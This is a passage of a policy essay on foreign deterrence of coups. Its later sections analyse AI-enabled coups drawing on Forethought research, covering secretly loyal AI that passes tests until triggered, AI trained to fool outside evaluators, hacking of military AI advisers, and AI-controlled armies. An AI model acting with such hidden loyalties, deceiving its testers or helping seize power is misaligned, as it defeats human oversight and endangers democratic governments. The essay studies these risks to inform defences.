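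The response to the attempted coup in Benin is the strongest evidence that outsiders will still act. Nigeria sent fighter jets within hours, at the Beninese government's request, and France provided surveillance and logistics. Most of Benin's army had stayed loyal, so the intervention supported a government that was already winning. Nigeria also had a strong interest in preventing another hostile junta on its border. In Europe, too, the neighbours of a country facing a coup may have more reason to act quickly than the United States.

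The norm against coups has always been weakest against executive coups. Foreign governments still recognise a president who closes parliament, and his ambassadors keep their posts. Other countries can wait to see what happens without formally changing anything, as the United States did in the first hours of the Korean crisis. The recent threats to democracy in Brazil and South Korea both came from sitting presidents, so this weakness matters more for richer democracies than the failures in Niger do.

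### Turning to China or Russia

Plotters who lose Western support can now look for another patron, as they could in the Cold War. About 1,000 American soldiers were in Niger at the time of the coup, and Washington tried to keep its drone base there while pressing for a return to civilian rule. In March 2024 the junta ended its military agreement with the United States. Russian instructors arrived in April, and the American soldiers had left by September. China's state oil company also advanced Niger $400 million against future oil deliveries.

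In the earlier numerical example, sanctions that cut the value of power from 100 to 60 deterred plotters who put their chance of success at 0.55. If a rival patron replaces 25 of the lost 40, the value of power rises to 85 and the chance of success the plotters need falls to 100/185, or 0.54. The coup is then worth attempting, even though the patron has replaced less than two-thirds of the loss.

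A US treaty ally can turn to China for weapons without leaving the alliance. After Thailand's 2014 coup, the United States suspended a few million dollars of military aid. The generals bought Chinese tanks and ordered a Chinese submarine, while Thailand remained a US ally. American officials who wanted to punish the junta more severely had to consider that doing so might push it closer to China.

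The new patrons, Russia and China, are not fully reliable either, and may not protect an officer who relies on them against his own people. Russia fought for years to keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria but did not save him when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024. China makes loans, buys exports and sells weapons, but it does not normally send troops to rescue foreign governments.

A junta in a rich democracy would find it much harder to replace the West. Its army would depend on American and European spare parts, and its companies on Western banks, software and, increasingly, American AI. Above all, its economy would need Western customers. The Chinese advance was a large sum for Niger, but Dutch companies sell more than that to the rest of the European Union in a day.

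## Would outside protection work against a coup carried out with advanced AI?

Foreign governments deter coups mainly by giving officers, officials and businessmen a reason not to help the plotters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people seize power without that help, even in an established democracy. If they are right, foreign governments would often be threatening people the plotters no longer needed.

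### How AI could replace the plotters' supporters

A president who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers to obey him, and in Seoul in December 2024 too few did. Davidson and his co-authors worry about an army in which robots and drones have replaced human soldiers and follow one leader's orders, even illegal ones. A leader could build such an army openly, because the head of state is often commander-in-chief and can argue that military AI should obey him. During a crisis with a rival power, officials may deploy the AI before anyone has decided what it should do when his orders conflict with the law.

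AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company chief who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, and the army might eventually buy weapons controlled by such systems. The weapons would pass their tests and behave normally until he told them to act.

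A small group could also gain a large advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. The group would have the equivalent of millions of experts in hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while its opponents had weaker systems. It might hack the army's drones or, if the army had no useful ones, build its own weapons in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm.

The plotters would not need to control the whole army. According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson has suggested that AI plotters could succeed if 10 per cent of military systems obeyed them and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

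Advanced AI could also help more ordinary coups. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The coup-makers Singh studied had to create that impression by capturing a radio station or bluffing a roomful of generals.

Powell and Thyne's data would leave out most coups carried out with advanced AI, because they would be executive coups or would be led by the head of a company, who is outside the state. Foreign governments have done least to prevent executive coups, so AI may increase the risk most where outside protection is weakest.

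### Conditions and objections

Davidson and his co-authors make their argument conditional on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, which it was far from doing when they wrote in April 2025. They also say a leader could use openly or secretly loyal AI in a coup only if the army or the government relied widely on AI.

AI has advanced quickly since then. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. This makes a hidden loyalty somewhat more plausible, because the head of a company would need fewer human researchers to help create one.

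Armies have automated much less. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th large command directing American forces (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines for the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

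The rules on AI and autonomous weapons are also unsettled. A US Senate panel had approved some by July 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" (Tan, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

A drone command is far from a robot army, and American forces still have about 1.3 million people on active duty. But plotters need only a few units that can reach the capital, so the size of the whole force matters less than whether any unit near Washington, Paris or Seoul could arrest a government without using soldiers. As of December 2026, there is no sign that one could.

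In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson himself describes several obstacles to such a coup. A company that hid a loyalty in its AI could not know what tests people would later invent, and someone might find the loyalty years later by testing a stored copy. Hundreds of specialised AI systems might also control an army's many kinds of equipment, and someone would have to build the same loyalty into enough of those systems without military reviewers noticing.

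The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objects that a company chief who can make AI hide its loyalty to him should worry that it is hiding its own aims from him too. Davidson replies that the company could have better tests than outsiders and could train the AI to fool only the outsiders' tests. But he accepts that this worry might make a company slower to put its AI into the army.

These obstacles matter less to a president, who can demand obedient AI openly and claim that the law entitles him to it. He would still have to overcome courts, legislators and perhaps rivals with equally good AI. Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up". He supports it by guessing that two necessary steps each have about a 40 per cent chance, which would give 16 per cent, not 10. He takes the danger seriously, but his estimate is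 not much evidence of its size.

### The plotters' choice with AI

Researchers on AI and democracy have written little about whether foreign governments could deter such a coup. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the conditions thought to have helped democracies arise and last, and argues that automation could undermine several of them. For example, rulers gave citizens the vote partly because they needed soldiers, and an automated army would end that need. But von Knebel largely omits democratic neighbours and similar outside conditions, judging them less central to the rise of democracy and harder to change. Whether they are harder to change is debatable, since the EU deliberately changed the incentives of more than a dozen applicant countries.

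Forethought wants allied countries to help oversee AI, but it does not examine sanctions or recognition as ways to deter plotters. Anyone judging whether these would still work has to rely mostly on past coups and the earlier model of the plotters' choice, in which p is the chance of success, V the value of power and C the cost of failure. In that model, with C at 100, sanctions that cut V from 100 to 60 deterred plotters who put p at 0.55.

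If AI raises p to 0.9, the expected gain is 0.9 × 60 = 54 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the coup is worth attempting despite the sanctions. To deter it, outsiders would have to push V below about 11 or, with V still at 60, raise C above 540. At a p of 0.99, V would have to fall to about 1, and no realistic sanctions make power over a rich country almost worthless.

AI could also make power worth more. A coup leader who can replace officials and workers with AI has fewer supporters to reward and fewer people who can later turn on him. If this raised V to 300, the same sanctions would leave it at 260. Plotters with only a 0.55 chance of success would then expect to gain 143 and lose 45, so they would go ahead even if AI had not improved their odds.

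Fewer accomplices also mean fewer leaks. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away. A plot involving 50 people then has a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of staying secret, while one involving five people has a 90 per cent chance. Allies have often relied on such leaks, as the United States did in Greece before 1967 and in Brazil in 2022. If a plot involved only one executive and his AI, allies might not learn of it and might have no accomplices to warn.

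However, AI would lower p if military systems reliably refused unlawful orders. A colonel who now needs a few hundred obedient men might find that most of his force would not obey him. Von Knebel also suggests that automation could give dictators a military advantage and so make coups against them less likely. AI might therefore reduce coups by officers while making it easier for leaders already in office to seize more power.

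### Troops, recognition, trade and careers

Foreign troops deter coups partly by frightening the plotters' soldiers, which would work less often if AI replaced those soldiers. In Manila in 1989, rebel pilots stayed on the ground when American jets appeared. AI pilots would have taken off if ordered to, so the Americans would have had to destroy the aircraft. An ally would therefore need forces that could defeat the plotters' machines within hours. But it might be more willing to intervene if it could send drones instead of risking its own soldiers.

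An ally's prompt statement of support for the elected government would have no effect on machines that follow one person's orders. It could still help where people do the fighting, especially if plotters had hacked the army's AI adviser, because an ally outside the hacked network could contradict the false advice. Officers would have to believe the statement was genuine, which is harder now that AI can imitate a foreign minister's face and voice. Allied armies could prepare for this by agreeing on secure channels.

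Foreign recognition might matter in another way if military AI followed the law. The AI would need a way to decide which of two rival governments was lawful. Davidson told AXRP that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith. Its designers could also let it consider foreign recognition, but few countries would accept giving other governments a say in whom their army obeys.

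Trade sanctions pressure a junta partly through businessmen, workers and taxpayers, whom rulers with advanced AI might need less. Forethought compares a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, since neither depends much on its citizens' prosperity. If AI could also replace striking workers, rulers could ignore much public anger.

An automated economy would still need imported chips, energy and raw materials. A small country such as Denmark would probably buy much of its AI from abroad, so sanctions by its suppliers could hurt it more than ordinary trade sanctions would now.

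Threats to officers' careers would probably lose the most deterrent effect. A leader with an automated army would have little reason to care what his colonels lost when allies ended military cooperation. Allies would instead have to influence the engineers, procurement officials and company executives who decide whose orders the AI follows. They could offer joint posts to the people who test military AI, much as NATO does for officers. Executives of large AI companies may be easier to deter, because much of their wealth is in shares that would collapse if foreign governments banned their products.

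AI could also make it unclear when allies should act. A government might replace its civil servants and soldiers with AI systems over several years, give a plausible reason for each step, and reveal its purpose only when resistance had become hopeless. Laws that suspend aid after a coup would be of little use, because foreign governments would have no obvious event to punish until it was too late.

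### Would rivalry with China make autocrats useful again?

A contest with China over AI could lead the United States to tolerate useful autocrats, as it did during the Cold War, though different countries would be most useful. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory they use. The Gulf monarchies have energy and money for data centres. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

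Boix expected a great power with a serious rival to support dictators in poor countries and democrats in richer ones, which would include the Netherlands and South Korea. But his argument was about the danger of revolution in poor countries. If the United States needs a chip factory, it may hesitate to punish whoever controls it, even in a rich country.

A junta in such a country would promise to maintain supplies, much as Turkish generals promised to stay in NATO. An elected government could offer the same supplies, so Washington would have little reason to sponsor a coup. But it would have a reason to accept one that had already succeeded, because sanctions would interrupt American companies' supply of chips. South Korea in 1961 is a closer precedent than Chile in 1973, because the United States first backed the South Korean government and then accepted the coup's leaders.

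Davidson argues that a new dictator of a smaller country who reached an agreement with the United States might be able to entrench himself permanently, even if most of the world's military power remained American. He is also wary of one country intervening in another's affairs, and he has no good answer to executive coups in countries that are already autocratic.

Rivalry with China could also make Washington act faster. If someone hacked an ally's military AI and took control of it, American officials could not at first rule out China. They would then have reason to help the elected government regain control even if they cared little about democracy. This would not help against a president who openly controlled his own army's AI and was friendly to Washington.

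### American chips, cloud services and models

Most allied countries depend on American AI, which gives the United States a new way to threaten coup plotters. Most sanctions make power less valuable after a coup, but cutting off AI during one could also make the coup less likely to succeed.

Suppose again that p is 0.9 with AI and 0.55 without it, and that later sanctions would cut V to 60. The coup is then worth attempting if p is above 0.625. If Washington would cut off the plotters' AI in time with probability q, their overall chance of success is 0.9 − 0.35q, which falls below 0.625 only if q is above about 0.79. A threat to cut off AI could therefore work where ordinary sanctions fail, but only if plotters were fairly sure that Washington would carry it out.

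A US export rule of November 2026 shows how far American control over chips already extends. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo.

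The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share, and chips whose owners change how they use them after the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases.

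The same rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The stated reason was the risk that chips would reach China through these countries. Thailand is a US treaty ally and Brazil a major non-NATO ally, so friendly relations with Washington did not exempt a country. The rule is good evidence that Washington can regulate how foreign companies use American chips, but since it was not designed to prevent coups, it is no evidence that Washington would use this power against one.

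Refusing licences for new chips would also work slowly, because the chips already in a country would keep running for years. US policy can also change quickly, so a junta could reasonably hope that Washington would later relax a refusal. In January 2026 the US government moved from a presumption of refusing licences to export certain advanced chips to China to deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

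Companies could cut off cloud services and AI models much faster, within hours of a coup, because they run the computers themselves. The United States did something similar to Ukraine, a friendly democracy, in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence for about a week to press the Ukrainian government over peace talks. The American company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that it supplied through a US government programme.

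Careful plotters would prepare for this by running a model on their own computers. Anyone can already download capable models from Chinese and other companies, and nobody can withdraw a copy afterwards. The November rule also formally abolished an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing that category. Davidson thinks that refusing to sell AI to autocracies would only delay them, because China would eventually supply it.

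Ukraine also shows why dependence on American AI could threaten an elected government. If Brazil's courts, banks and army had relied heavily on American AI in 2025, the Trump administration could have threatened to cut off access, as well as imposing tariffs, to stop Bolsonaro's trial. A supplier or its government might also give a military AI system a hidden loyalty. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might do this, but an ally that builds the system could do so much more easily. The dispute over Greenland gives Denmark a reason to consider this risk before buying American military AI.

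Davidson suggests selling AI with safeguards that stop it from helping with an executive coup. Filan doubts that buyers would trust that the seller had made no other changes. Independent inspectors might help, if buyers let them see the model and its training data.

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several companies. This protects against one dishonest supplier, but if all the companies are American, the US government could pressure them all. Forethought also favours developing leading AI systems and making chips in more than one country. That would protect elected governments from foreign interference, but also make a junta in any of those countries harder to punish.

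### A coup in the leading AI power

Outside protection has usually come from stronger countries, so it is hard to see who would protect the United States. Forethought argues that very rapid progress in AI could let one country dominate all others. A successful coup in the leading country, which is now the United States and could possibly be China in future, could then give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

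No ally could protect an American president from a coup the way American jets protected Corazon Aquino. Trade sanctions would also hurt the United States less than they would hurt a country like the Netherlands, because exports are about 11 per cent of American national income and more than 80 per cent of Dutch national income. The allies' best means of pressure would be the chip supply. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines and Taiwan stopped shipping chips, American AI would grow more slowly. But the plotters would still have the chips they used to take power, and they could retaliate by cutting the allies off from AI, weapons and military protection.

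Davidson does not expect a democratic United States to dominate other countries completely, even if it leads in AI. Many powerful Americans value trade and view countries such as Britain favourably, and competition between companies would keep the price of AI down. An American dictator could make those companies charge extortionate prices and ignore foreigners' interests. American checks and balances may therefore protect Britain or Denmark more than NATO does, since a US government that had taken power in a coup would be unlikely to defend elected governments elsewhere.

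Allies would have more influence before a coup than after one. Forethought says that if the United States put its most advanced AI work into a single government project, allied nations should ideally help oversee it. It also recommends letting trusted foreign officials use AI that is especially good at political strategy, so that no small group has sole access. Davidson suggests that companies store copies of their models securely, so that others could test them for hidden loyalties years later. An allied country could keep a copy out of reach of an American plotter who wanted to destroy the evidence, but each extra copy would give thieves another target.

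The United States would have to agree to such arrangements and keep to them. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions about AI. In it, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended most nuclear cooperation, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.
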